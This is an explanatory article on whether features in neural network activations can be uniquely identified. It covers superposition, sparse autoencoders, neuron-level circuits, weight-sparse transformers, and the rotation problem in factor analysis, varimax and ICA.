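# Identifiability of features in sparse and dense neural representations

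## What does it mean to identify a feature in a neural representation?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into long lists of numbers and transforms those lists layer by layer. An activation vector is the list at one layer for one input, or for one token (a word or piece of a word) of a text. Researchers try to split activation vectors into features, which are components that each represent one property of the input, such as that a text is in French or that a sentence is a question. A feature is identifiable when only one candidate for it fits the data and a set of stated assumptions, but often many candidates fit.

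People use extracted features to monitor what a model is processing and to steer its behaviour. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) regard identifiability as a minimum requirement for these uses, since two incompatible accounts of the same network cannot both be right.

Features differ from concepts, which here means properties that a person can name. A network may have no feature for a given concept, and it may have features that match no concept.

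### Directions in activation space

Each number in an activation vector is the activation of one neuron. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts rather than one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives a further reason to look beyond individual neurons in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The layers of a transformer communicate through the residual stream, a running sum to which each layer adds its output. Individual neurons have no special status in the residual stream, because rotating its coordinate system and adjusting the weights to match would leave the computation unchanged. Inside an MLP block (the part of a layer that transforms each token's vector on its own), a nonlinear function acts on every neuron separately, so there is more reason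 to treat a single neuron there as a meaningful unit.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, features correspond to directions, which may cut across many neurons. An activation vector is then a weighted sum:

x = Az = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M

Here x is the activation vector, each column aᵢ of the matrix A is the direction of one feature, and zᵢ is the strength of that feature on this input. The activation vector for a question in French would contain some of the French direction and some of the question direction. The strong version of the hypothesis is that every concept is represented this way, and the weak version is that only some are. Barez and colleagues find support for the weak version in the success of steering and of linear probes (simple classifiers that read a property off the activation vector). They also find enough counterexamples to treat the hypothesis as a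 useful approximation rather than a law.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) points out that researchers have rarely defined the hypothesis formally. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split it into two claims. Linear representation means that x = Az. Linear accessibility means that each strength zᵢ can also be read back with a weighted sum of the neurons, so that some probe vector bᵢ makes bᵢ · x close to zᵢ. The probe vector need not equal the feature's direction, but it must be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features. Suppose "cat" lies along (1, 0) and "happy" lies along the overlapping direction (0.6, 0.8). The probe (1, −0.75) gives exactly 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", though it points along neither.

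Accessibility also requires more neurons. If at most k features are active at once, a nonlinear method can recover their strengths from a number of neurons roughly proportional to k, but Garg and colleagues prove that linear readout needs a number that grows almost as fast as k². In both cases, the total number of features can be exponential in the number of neurons.

### Superposition, and three things called sparse

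In superposition, a representation stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not orthogonal. Reading one feature then also picks up some of the others, so the representation is useful only if a decoder can still recover each feature despite this interference.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features are stored in one dimension as +1 and −1, so that x = z₁ − z₂. Let each feature be on, with strength 1, independently with probability p. A decoder that takes a positive x as the first feature and a negative x as the second is wrong only when both are on and cancel, which happens with probability p². At p = 0.01 this decoder recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature, while the best linear decoder recovers 50% however rare the features become. *From Data Statistics to Feature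 Geometry* (2026) uses the term non-linear superposition for features that some decoder can recover but no linear one can.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though the features do not overlap.

The example depends on features being rare. The terms "sparse" and "dense" are ambiguous here because they describe three different quantities. The first is the share of inputs on which a single feature is on, called the feature's density. The second is the number of features that are on at once for a single input. A list of feature strengths is k-sparse when at most k of them are nonzero. The third is the number of neurons that take part in a single feature.

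Artificial data from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) show that how often a feature is on, how many features are on at once, and how many neurons a feature involves are separate properties. The researchers drew 3,200 feature directions at random in a space of 100 dimensions and switched each feature on with probability 0.00625. Each feature is therefore rarely on, and only about 20 are on at once, but nearly every feature involves all 100 neurons. In a second version, the probabilities ranged from about 0.0003% to about 6%, while the average number of features on at once stayed at 20. That number therefore gives little information about how often any particular feature is on. Even a feature that was always on would be only one of about 20 on at once, and the code would still be sparse.

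### How a sparse autoencoder splits a vector

In a real network nobody knows A or z. Researchers usually estimate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few active units out of a large set. Its units are called latents, to keep them apart from the features they are supposed to capture. The SAE computes

ẑ = σ(Wx + b)  and  x̂ = Dẑ + c

The encoder multiplies the activation vector by the weights W, adds an offset b, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. What remains is the code ẑ, the list of latent activations for this input. The decoder multiplies each activation by the latent's direction, a column of D, adds these up with an offset c, and returns the reconstruction x̂. The full set of decoder directions is the dictionary. It is overcomplete when it has more directions than the activation vector has dimensions,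 commonly 16 to 64 times as many. Training in the original design minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖ẑ‖₁

over a large sample of activation vectors. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute latent activations, and λ sets the price of activity. The decoder directions usually have length one. Without that constraint, as Barez and colleagues explain, training could shrink all activations and lengthen all directions to compensate, which lowers the penalty without making anything sparser.

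As a side effect, the L1 penalty rewards smaller activations even when the set of active latents stays the same. Later designs therefore control the number of active latents more directly. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) introduced the JumpReLU SAE, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) relaxed the older TopK rule, and *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) allowed negative activations. The table shows each rule and its effect on four latents whose values before σ are 3, 1, −4 and 0.5.

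| Design | How it enforces sparsity | Resulting code |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | Sets negative values to zero; training penalises the sum of activations | 3, 1, 0, 0.5 |
| TopK (k = 2) | Keeps the k largest values for each input | 3, 1, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK (average of 2) | Keeps the largest values across a whole batch, so the number varies by input | Depends on the rest of the batch |
| JumpReLU (threshold 2) | Keeps values above a threshold learned for each latent; training penalises the number of active latents | 3, 0, 0, 0 |
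| AbsTopK (k = 2) | Keeps the k values largest in size, whatever their sign | 3, 0, −4, 0 |

AbsTopK allows negative activations. The other four rules do not, so they need two latents with opposite directions to represent a two-way contrast such as male and female. Zhu and colleagues also show that the encoders with ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU each amount to a single step of a classical algorithm for finding sparse codes, with learned weights in place of the dictionary. The classical algorithm repeats this step many times. An SAE runs it only once, which makes it fast but can give a worse code than its own dictionary allows.

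The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance:

1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − mean of x‖²)

Explained variance is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that does no better than always returning the average vector. A high value does not show that the dictionary is right. In the artificial data with unequal probabilities, three of the four SAE designs that Korznikov and colleagues tried explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features.

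### Four questions that are easy to run together

Someone who claims to have identified a feature may mean that the decomposition is mathematically unique given the assumptions, that repeated training runs produce the same result, that the result matches what the network uses, or that a person can name it.

Features still count as unique if the only freedom left is to reorder them, double a direction and halve its strength, or, where strengths may be negative, flip the sign of both. Ruling out any other freedom requires a proof. For example, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove uniqueness in this sense for sufficiently sparse and varied codes.

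A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next. Suppose a layer has two dimensions, the network represents "French" along (1, 0) and "question" along (0, 1), and every input has exactly one of the two properties, in varying strength. All activation vectors then lie on two rays, and only one pair of directions can reconstruct every vector with a single active latent, so the decomposition is unique. Training can still fail to find it. If the same latent is active on every input from the start, the other never activates, so it gets no training signal and stays where it began. Another run with a better initialization finds both directions. Such dead latents are common. Shi and colleagues cite a case in which they made up 90% of a large dictionary until the developers took countermeasures.

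Now suppose French and questions always occur together, with equal strength. Every vector then lies along (1, 1), and every run that fits the data returns that one direction. But a later layer may use the first coordinate to choose the language of the reply and the second to choose its form. In that case the network uses two features but the SAE has only one latent, and more data of the same kind will not reveal the difference. Peng and colleagues exclude such data by assumption, because features that always occur together are impossible to separate.

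Finally, a direction that the network does use may track a regularity in text that people have no word for. Conversely, a latent can have a convincing name even though training did little to shape its direction. This is probably the greater danger in practice, because a good label is persuasive. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on a language model while keeping parts of the SAEs at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on an automated test of interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

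Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, and three of the levels concern what the network uses. One is whether the model behaves as before when the activation vector is replaced with its reconstruction. Another is whether changing a single feature affects behaviour through the expected pathway. The most demanding is whether an account in terms of features predicts the results of interventions not used to build it. Two weaker levels concern only whether the activation vector carries a feature's value and how well a decoder can read it. A probe may pass both while the directions that generated the data remain undetermined.

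Nelson and colleagues focus on agreement between runs because researchers can measure it without knowing the true features. They argue that good recovery of any true set of features requires such agreement. That holds for the dictionary as a whole, but two runs with too few latents could each recover a different part of the true set.

### Comparing two dictionaries

Measuring agreement between two SAEs requires matching the latents in one to the latents in the other. Researchers usually start with cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Where activations can be negative, researchers take the absolute value, since a direction and its opposite can then represent the same feature.

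The simplest way to compare two dictionaries is to match each latent in one to the nearest direction in the other, but this can count one direction twice. Suppose latents P and Q in one SAE have similarities of 0.9 and 0.85 to latent R in another, and only 0.1 and 0.2 to latent S. Nearest-neighbour matching gives both P and Q a good match, R. The Hungarian algorithm avoids this double counting by pairing the two dictionaries one to one so that the total similarity is as large as possible. It pairs P with R and Q with S, which shows Q's poor fit.

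Given such a pairing, one can report the average similarity, as Nelson and colleagues do, or the share of latents whose similarity to their partner passes a threshold, usually 0.7. Peng and colleagues adopt this threshold from Paulo and Belrose. They count the largest possible number of one-to-one pairs above it, and also count only the pairs in which neither latent has another candidate above it.

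A cosine similarity of 0.7 is far above chance, because two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero. But directions with a similarity of 0.7 are still about 46 degrees apart, and about half of the squared length of each is orthogonal to the other. It also matters whether a study reports the average similarity or the share of pairs that match, because an average of 0.8 can mean that all pairs are fairly similar, or that four fifths are identical and the rest unrelated.

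Two SAEs with the same dictionary of directions may still encode an input with different latents. Suppose the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, and each input may use two latents. The vector (2, 1) is exactly twice the first direction plus the second, but it is also exactly the first plus √2 times the third. Nelson and colleagues prove that some dictionaries allow this kind of ambiguity between codes whatever continuous encoder one starts from. They therefore compare the codes as well as the dictionaries, by measuring the overlap of the active sets. After pairing the latents, they divide the number active in both SAEs by the number active in either. If two SAEs encode (2, 1) in these two ways, every pair of directions has a cosine similarity of 1, but only one of the three latents is active in both, so the overlap is one third.

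## Do networks store concepts in single neurons or spread them over many?

Networks do both. A concept can line up with one neuron at one point in a layer and be spread over thousands of numbers one matrix multiplication later. Which happens depends on whether the architecture treats individual coordinates differently from other directions, and on how rarely the features are active.

### Coordinates with a special status

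An MLP block multiplies each token's vector by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number separately, and then multiplies by a second weight matrix, which returns the vector to the size of the residual stream. The numbers just after the nonlinear function are the MLP activations, one per neuron. The numbers after the second multiplication are the MLP outputs.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls a set of coordinate axes a privileged basis when something about the architecture encourages features to line up with the axes. The nonlinear function does this for MLP activations. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). ReLU therefore gives a different result when applied in rotated coordinates.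 No such function acts on the separate coordinates of the MLP outputs, so their axes are no more privileged than those of the residual stream.

A privileged basis does not guarantee one feature per neuron. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must help represent more than one.

### A toy model of superposition

Elhage and colleagues knew of no clear demonstration of superposition in a neural network, so they built very small networks and fed them features of their own making. Each feature has strength zero on most inputs and a random strength between 0 and 1 on the rest. The network squeezes the list of strengths z into a shorter vector x and tries to recover it:

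x = Az  and  ẑ = ReLU(Aᵀx + b)

Training adjusts the directions in A and the offsets b to minimise the sum of Iᵢ(zᵢ − ẑᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

A network with only two dimensions for five features of unequal importance stored more of them at lower densities. When the features were on for most inputs, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At a density of 20% it stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 10% it stored all five as a pentagon. The table gives the interference in each arrangement, calculated for directions of length one, before the offset and ReLU are applied.

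| Arrangement | Features stored | Readings of the other stored features when one feature is on at strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two directions at right angles | 2 | 0 |
| Two opposite pairs | 4 | −1 for the opposite feature, 0 for the other two |
| Pentagon | 5 | 0.31 for each neighbour, −0.81 for each of the other two |

ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, so an opposite pair fails only when both of its features are on, as in the earlier example of two features in one dimension. In the pentagon, a feature that is on gives each of its neighbours a false positive reading of 0.31. An offset of −0.31 removes these false readings but also lowers the feature's own reading from 1 to 0.69. Training can partly make up for this by lengthening the directions.

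The damage is greater when several features are on at once. Suppose two features that are not neighbours in the pentagon are both on at strength 1. Each then has a reading of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the feature between them, which is off, has a reading of 0.62. If each of the five features is on for 10% of inputs, two or more are on together for about 8% of inputs. At a density of 50%, this happens for 81% of inputs, which is too often for the pentagon to be useful.

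For inputs with exactly one feature on, at strength 1, the loss is proportional to

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖aᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ ReLU(aⱼ · aᵢ + bⱼ)²

The left-hand sum is the loss from misreading the active feature, and it shrinks as the network represents more features. The right-hand sum is the loss from interference. A pair of features with a negative dot product adds nothing to it if the offset is zero or negative. Without the ReLU, negative interference adds as much loss as positive interference, so the best network stores only as many features as it has dimensions, however rare the features are.

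Elhage and colleagues compared three ways to store two features in one dimension: store only the first, store only the second, or store both in opposite directions. As the features' density or relative importance changes, the best option switches abruptly from one to another. Features that are usually on get their own dimension or none, while rare ones share. In most of these experiments all features had the same density, so lowering it also reduced the number of features on at once, and the effects of these two changes are hard to separate.

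The networks also tended to put features that occur together at right angles and features that never occur together in opposite directions. When they lacked room for both members of a correlated pair, a and b, they stored the mixture (a + b)/√2. In a test with three such pairs in two dimensions, every feature kept its own direction at densities up to about 5%, and all three pairs had merged by about 25%.

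None of these networks has a privileged basis, since the short vector x can rotate freely. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer, which turned its coordinates into neurons. They used ten features and five neurons, trained 1,000 networks for each density they showed, and kept the one with the lowest loss. At densities of 50% and above, each neuron represented one feature. Between 20% and 50%, three neurons still represented one feature each, while the other two shared three more. Below about 8%, every neuron was polysemantic. At 4% and below, each feature corresponded to one of the ten possible pairs of neurons.

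In these toy networks, the same architecture can store features in single neurons or spread them over several, depending only on how often the features are active. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear which results would carry over to real networks. The toy networks only reproduce their input, while a language model computes with its features, and nobody knows in advance how often a language model's features are active.

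### How many neurons a task needs

Many researchers concluded that neurons were poor units of analysis and turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested that conclusion on Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta language model with about 459,000 MLP neurons. They looked for circuits, small sets of units that can produce a particular behaviour on their own.

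The researchers tested subject–verb agreement in four sentence patterns, from a bare subject to a subject followed by a relative clause. After "The secretary near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "has" to "have", even though the plural "cars" is closer to the verb. For each pattern, they took 300 sentence pairs, each matching a singular-subject sentence with a plural-subject one. They scored every unit by its estimated effect on the model's preference for the correct verb form and kept the highest-scoring units as the circuit. They then held all other units of the same kind at their average activations and measured the preference on 40 new pairs.

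Let m be the preference, measured as the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms. The two measures of a circuit are

faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

completeness = (m(all but the circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means that every unit of that kind stays at its average. Suppose the preference is 4 in the full model, 0.5 with nothing, 3.65 with only the circuit, and 0.85 with everything except the circuit. Faithfulness is then 0.9 and completeness 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because removing it should destroy the behaviour.

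Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs with the same performance. Each layer has only 4,096 outputs, compared with 14,336 activations, yet a circuit needs far more of the outputs. This is because each neuron writes to many output coordinates, so the last matrix multiplication spreads an effect from one neuron over the whole output vector. Earlier comparisons had used MLP outputs to represent "neurons", which made SAEs look better than they would have against MLP activations.

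At this stage the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than those made of SAE latents. The scores came from integrated gradients, which moves a unit's activation in small steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the paired sentence, averages the gradient of m over those steps, and multiplies the average by the total change in activation. These scores can be noisy. Relevance patching (RelP) needs only one gradient, computed in a simplified copy of the model. The copy treats the attention weights, the normalisation divisors and part of the neurons' nonlinearity as constants for the given sentence, so most of it is linear. Llama's neurons also multiply two numbers that both depend on the input. A plain gradient would count their joint effect twice, so RelP halves it.

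With RelP, about 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching the best circuits of SAE latents. The researchers tested these circuits in the original model, so the simplifications affected only the choice of neurons. Neurons also did well when the method used single sentences instead of matched pairs. In Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model from Google, MLP activations again gave circuits about 100 times smaller than MLP outputs and came close to SAE latents. The larger Gemma 2 9B showed the same pattern.

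The parity may be partly because some SAE latents closely match single neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested this on SAEs with 262,144 latents, trained on the MLP outputs of one layer of Gemma 3 4B. For 4.4% of the latents, both the encoder and decoder directions had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.5 with the output weights of the same neuron. These latents accounted for 19% of all latent activity. The 0.5 threshold is lower than the usual 0.7, so some of the matches may be loose.

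Arora and colleagues also traced how a model answers a two-step question, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Across 50 such questions, changing one neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state.

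These results show that few neurons matter for a given task, but the paper also contains evidence that some neurons don't have a single meaning across all inputs. One neuron in the agreement circuit has strong positive activations on the English word "it" and strong negative ones on various Russian nouns and pronouns. In an addition task, another neuron contributes almost only when the sum ends in 7, but its automatically generated description is about the format of years. The researchers also removed 12 neurons from their question-answering circuits by hand because these neurons were active on every input.

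Superposition is compatible with small circuits. If a neuron represents several rare features, most of them will be inactive in sentences that follow one pattern, and the neuron will appear to represent only one. Elhage and colleagues saw something similar when they stored two groups of ten correlated features in ten dimensions. The network as a whole used superposition, but the directions within each group were nearly at right angles.

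The difficulty returns when one tries to explain the network on all inputs at once. Features that share neurons also share connections, some of which serve no purpose and exist only because of the overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider such connections a central obstacle to extending explanations of single examples to the whole model.

### Training networks with mostly zero weights

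One can also limit how widely a network can spread its features across neurons while training it, rather than try to separate the features after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small language models trained on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. "Sparse" here describes the connections, although the researchers also allowed only a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero.

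A neuron with few connections can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many coordinates. Sparse connections also give the residual stream something close to a privileged basis, because rotating the coordinates would make the zero weights nonzero.

To measure the benefit, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each. Among models with the same overall quality of prediction, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models. One circuit from a sparse model, with 12 units and 9 connections, closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The first MLP block produces one signal that marks any opening quote and another that is positive for double quotes and negative for single quotes. Ten layers later,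 an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the quote's type to the end of the string.

Understanding a circuit can yield testable predictions. In another task, the model must decide whether to close one list or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all preceding tokens, so a very long list should dilute the average and cause the model to mistake a nested list for a flat one. The model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

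The circuits may still misdescribe the network. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* repeated the experiment on simple English sentences and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the same search also found a circuit of about 30 units for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, compared with about 10 units for a sensible pronoun task. Some units also had a different role in the circuit than in the full model. When the search used only sentences with one male and one female name, many of the resulting circuits failed completely on sentences where both names had the same gender, although the full model got 81% of those cases right.

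These failures concern the search for circuits, not the training of sparse models. They may also overstate the problem for Gao and colleagues, because the replication set removed units to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with their average activation. A reader of the replication suspected that circuits of neurons in dense models have the same problem, but had not checked. The risk is probably smaller for Arora and colleagues, because they rank units by estimated effect instead of searching for a combination that gives the right answer.

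Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights on ordinary text rather than circuits for specific tasks. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. The rule counted only if it applied to at most half of all tokens and accounted for at least three quarters of the weight's effect on new text. About 15% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models passed, compared with 0.4% in an ordinary dense model, but the two models also differ in their training data. In a fairer comparison, between models with the same architecture and training stories, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights have no short description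 of this kind.

Gao and colleagues likewise found that only some units in their circuits have the same meaning across all training text. For harder tasks, concepts are often still spread over several units that also have other functions. A little superposition may be useful even in a sparse network, or the models may be too narrow, with thousands of units per layer where large SAEs have millions.

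A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as a dense model of similar ability, partly because current chips multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. Making a model of fixed size sparser also makes it less capable. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is both more capable and easier to interpret. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect the method to produce a frontier model.

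OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) names two directions for further work, more efficient training and the extraction of sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues began work on extraction by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other at every layer. When they changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model and used the bridges to apply the change to the dense model, it became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. Each bridge works like an SAE whose latents are the activations of the sparse model. The steering tests do not address whether the dense model's activations have only one such translation.

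## Why can a dense code be split in many equally good ways?

Activations always have many such translations unless some assumption rules the others out. Take any split x = Az of an activation vector into directions and strengths, and any invertible matrix R. Then

Az = (AR⁻¹)(Rz)

because R⁻¹ undoes R. The columns of AR⁻¹ are a new set of directions and Rz is a new list of strengths. Together they rebuild every activation vector exactly as well as the old pair did. Suppose "French" lies along (1, 0), "question" lies along (0, 1), and an input has strengths 3 and 1. One can also describe this input with the diagonal directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, at strengths 2.83 and 1.41. Both descriptions add up to (3, 1), so the reconstruction error cannot favour either.

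In a sparse code most strengths are zero, and most choices of R make the code less sparse by turning zeros into other numbers. If every feature is on for every input, the code has no zeros, so any evidence for one set of axes over another must come from how the strengths vary across inputs.

### What the covariance leaves open

The simplest such evidence is the covariance, which measures how much each number in the activation vector varies and how strongly each pair varies together. Suppose the strengths, which statisticians call factors, are uncorrelated and, to fix the scale, each have variance 1. The covariance of x is then AAᵀ. If R is a rotation, its inverse is Rᵀ, so the new directions are ARᵀ and the covariance becomes ARᵀRAᵀ, which is AAᵀ again. The covariance can therefore rule out stretching and shearing, but not rotation.

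Principal component analysis (PCA) uses only the covariance of the data. Its first axis is the direction in which the data vary most, and each later axis is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the earlier ones. If the true feature directions are perpendicular and contribute different amounts of variance, PCA finds them. If they are perpendicular but contribute equal amounts, any perpendicular axes meet PCA's criterion equally well. If the feature directions are not perpendicular, PCA returns the wrong directions.

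Statistics beyond the covariance can help identify the original axes, except when the factors are Gaussian. Two independent Gaussian factors with variance 1 have a joint density proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. The cloud of points looks the same after any rotation, so no amount of data will reveal the original axes. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, cite James Clerk Maxwell's 1860 theorem that Gaussian factors are the only independent factors whose joint distribution stays the same under every rotation. If independent factors have any other distribution, the data contain some information about their axes.

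### Two factors that are rarely on

Suppose each of two independent factors is on with probability p. When a factor is on, its strength is Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/p, so its overall variance is 1. The covariance is the same on all axes, but the kurtosis is not. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a Gaussian and higher for distributions with more extreme values. For each factor, it is p × 3/p² = 3/p.

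After a rotation, each coordinate is a mixture a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ with a₁² + a₂² = 1. If κ is the kurtosis of the original factors, the mixture has kurtosis

3 + (κ − 3)(a₁⁴ + a₂⁴)

a formula that Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference*, derive for any number of factors. At 45 degrees, a₁⁴ and a₂⁴ are both 1/4, so the mixture keeps half of the excess over 3.

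The expected number of nonzero coordinates can also distinguish the true axes from the turned ones. On the true axes, it is 2p. On the turned axes, both coordinates are nonzero whenever either factor is on, so the expected number is 2(1 − (1 − p)²).

| p | Kurtosis on the true axes | Kurtosis after a 45-degree turn | Expected nonzero coordinates on the true axes | Expected nonzero coordinates after the turn |
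|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 | 151.5 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 16.5 | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Both signals weaken as the factors become denser, and at p = 1 both are gone.

Near the true axes, the number of nonzero coordinates is more sensitive to rotation than the kurtosis is. At p = 0.1, a turn of only 10 degrees lowers the kurtosis from 30 to 28.4 but raises the expected number of nonzero coordinates to 0.38. A little noise also makes every coordinate nonzero while hardly changing the kurtosis.

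In a large representation, most directions look almost Gaussian even if every feature is rarely active. A direction that mixes m independent features equally has kurtosis 3 + (κ − 3)/m, where κ is the kurtosis of each feature. With 100 features, a kurtosis of 30 shrinks to about 3.3, close to the Gaussian value of 3. The true axes are therefore a few exceptions among nearly Gaussian directions, and one has to search for them.

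### The dispute over rotation

Psychologists argued about this problem long before anyone studied it in neural networks. Factor analysis summarises many measurements, such as students' answers to exam questions, with a few underlying factors. In the 1930s, Louis Leon Thurstone wanted each factor to be a meaningful category, such as verbal or mathematical ability. Critics, among them Charles Spearman, objected that the axes are arbitrary because one can rotate the factors without changing the fit. In 1956, Anderson and Rubin proved that this is true for Gaussian factors.

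Thurstone looked for "simple structure", the rotation that leaves the fewest nonzero entries in each row of the table of factors. He later recalled that this plausible idea met a "storm of protest from the statisticians". To check for simple structure, he plotted the factors in pairs and looked for "radial streaks", in which most points lie near the origin or along two lines. The rotation should align these lines with the axes. If the points fill a disc evenly, no choice of axes is convincing. Thurstone believed that clear streaks made the solution unique, but he had no proof.

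Thurstone rotated factors by hand. In 1958 Henry Kaiser published varimax, which finds a rotation by maximising

Σ_ℓ [ (1/n) Σᵢ u_iℓ⁴ − ((1/n) Σᵢ u_iℓ²)² ]

where u_iℓ is the strength of factor ℓ on input i after the rotation, and n is the number of inputs. The bracket is the variance of the squared strengths of one factor, which is large when a few strengths are big and the rest are near zero. After PCA, if one also rescales every component to the same variance, the second term no longer depends on the rotation. Varimax then simply maximises the average fourth power. In the two-factor example it picks the true axes for any p below 1.

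Rohe and Zeng recount that for decades, textbooks reported both that the rotation is arbitrary and that rotated factors are often easier to interpret. They explain this by arguing that varimax often recovers the true factors. They show that in a broad class of models, PCA returns a version of the true factors that has been centred, made uncorrelated with equal variance, and multiplied by an unknown rotation. If the factors are independent and each has a kurtosis above 3, the rotation that maximises the expected varimax score is exactly the one that undoes the unknown rotation, up to order and sign. They also prove that with noisy data, the estimates converge on the true factors as the amount of data grows.

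Rohe and Zeng also prove that any variable that is zero more than five sixths of the time, but not always, has a kurtosis above 3. By looking for zeros, Thurstone was in effect checking the condition under which varimax works. To illustrate, Rohe and Zeng recorded which of 102,660 words appeared in each of 300,000 New York Times articles. Plots of eight leading principal components showed streaks that were not aligned with the axes, and varimax rotated them into alignment.

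Han and Zhang prove that with k factors, varimax fails if there are fewer than roughly k² samples, and that slightly more than k² samples are enough when the kurtosis is well above 3. Their guarantee requires more and more samples as the kurtosis approaches 3. For 768 factors, one for each dimension of the residual stream in the smallest GPT-2 model, k² is about 590,000. This is only a rough guide because the theorem doesn't specify the constants.

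### Density is not itself the barrier

In the two-factor example, the axes cannot be identified at p = 1 because the factors are then Gaussian, not because they are always on. If each factor is instead a coin flip that gives +1 or −1, both are still on for every input, but the data lie on the four corners of a square, which looks different after a 45-degree turn. The kurtosis is 1 along the true axes and 2 along the diagonals.

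Here the true axes have the lowest kurtosis, so varimax would pick the diagonals. A search for the sparsest code would also pick them, because every corner has exactly one nonzero coordinate on the diagonals. But the diagonal coordinates are not independent, since one is zero exactly when the other is not. Assuming sparsity and assuming independence therefore each give a unique answer, but the answers differ. Which one matches the network's features depends on which assumption is true of them.

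Independent component analysis (ICA) is the standard method for the second assumption. It first whitens the data, rescaling them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Only a rotation then remains unknown, and ICA chooses the one that makes the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible, whether their kurtosis is above or below 3. With enough data, it recovers the factors up to order and sign if they are independent, at most one is Gaussian, and there are no more factors than dimensions. A feature can therefore be on for every input and still be identifiable. In superposition, there are more factors than dimensions, so recovery depends on sparsity instead.

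In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied ICA to the residual streams of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, using a million activation vectors per layer. A standard algorithm run on the raw vectors converged in only 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. After they scaled every vector to length one and accepted a layer once 95% of its components had converged, 10 layers met the criterion. For difficult layers, they reduced the number of components.

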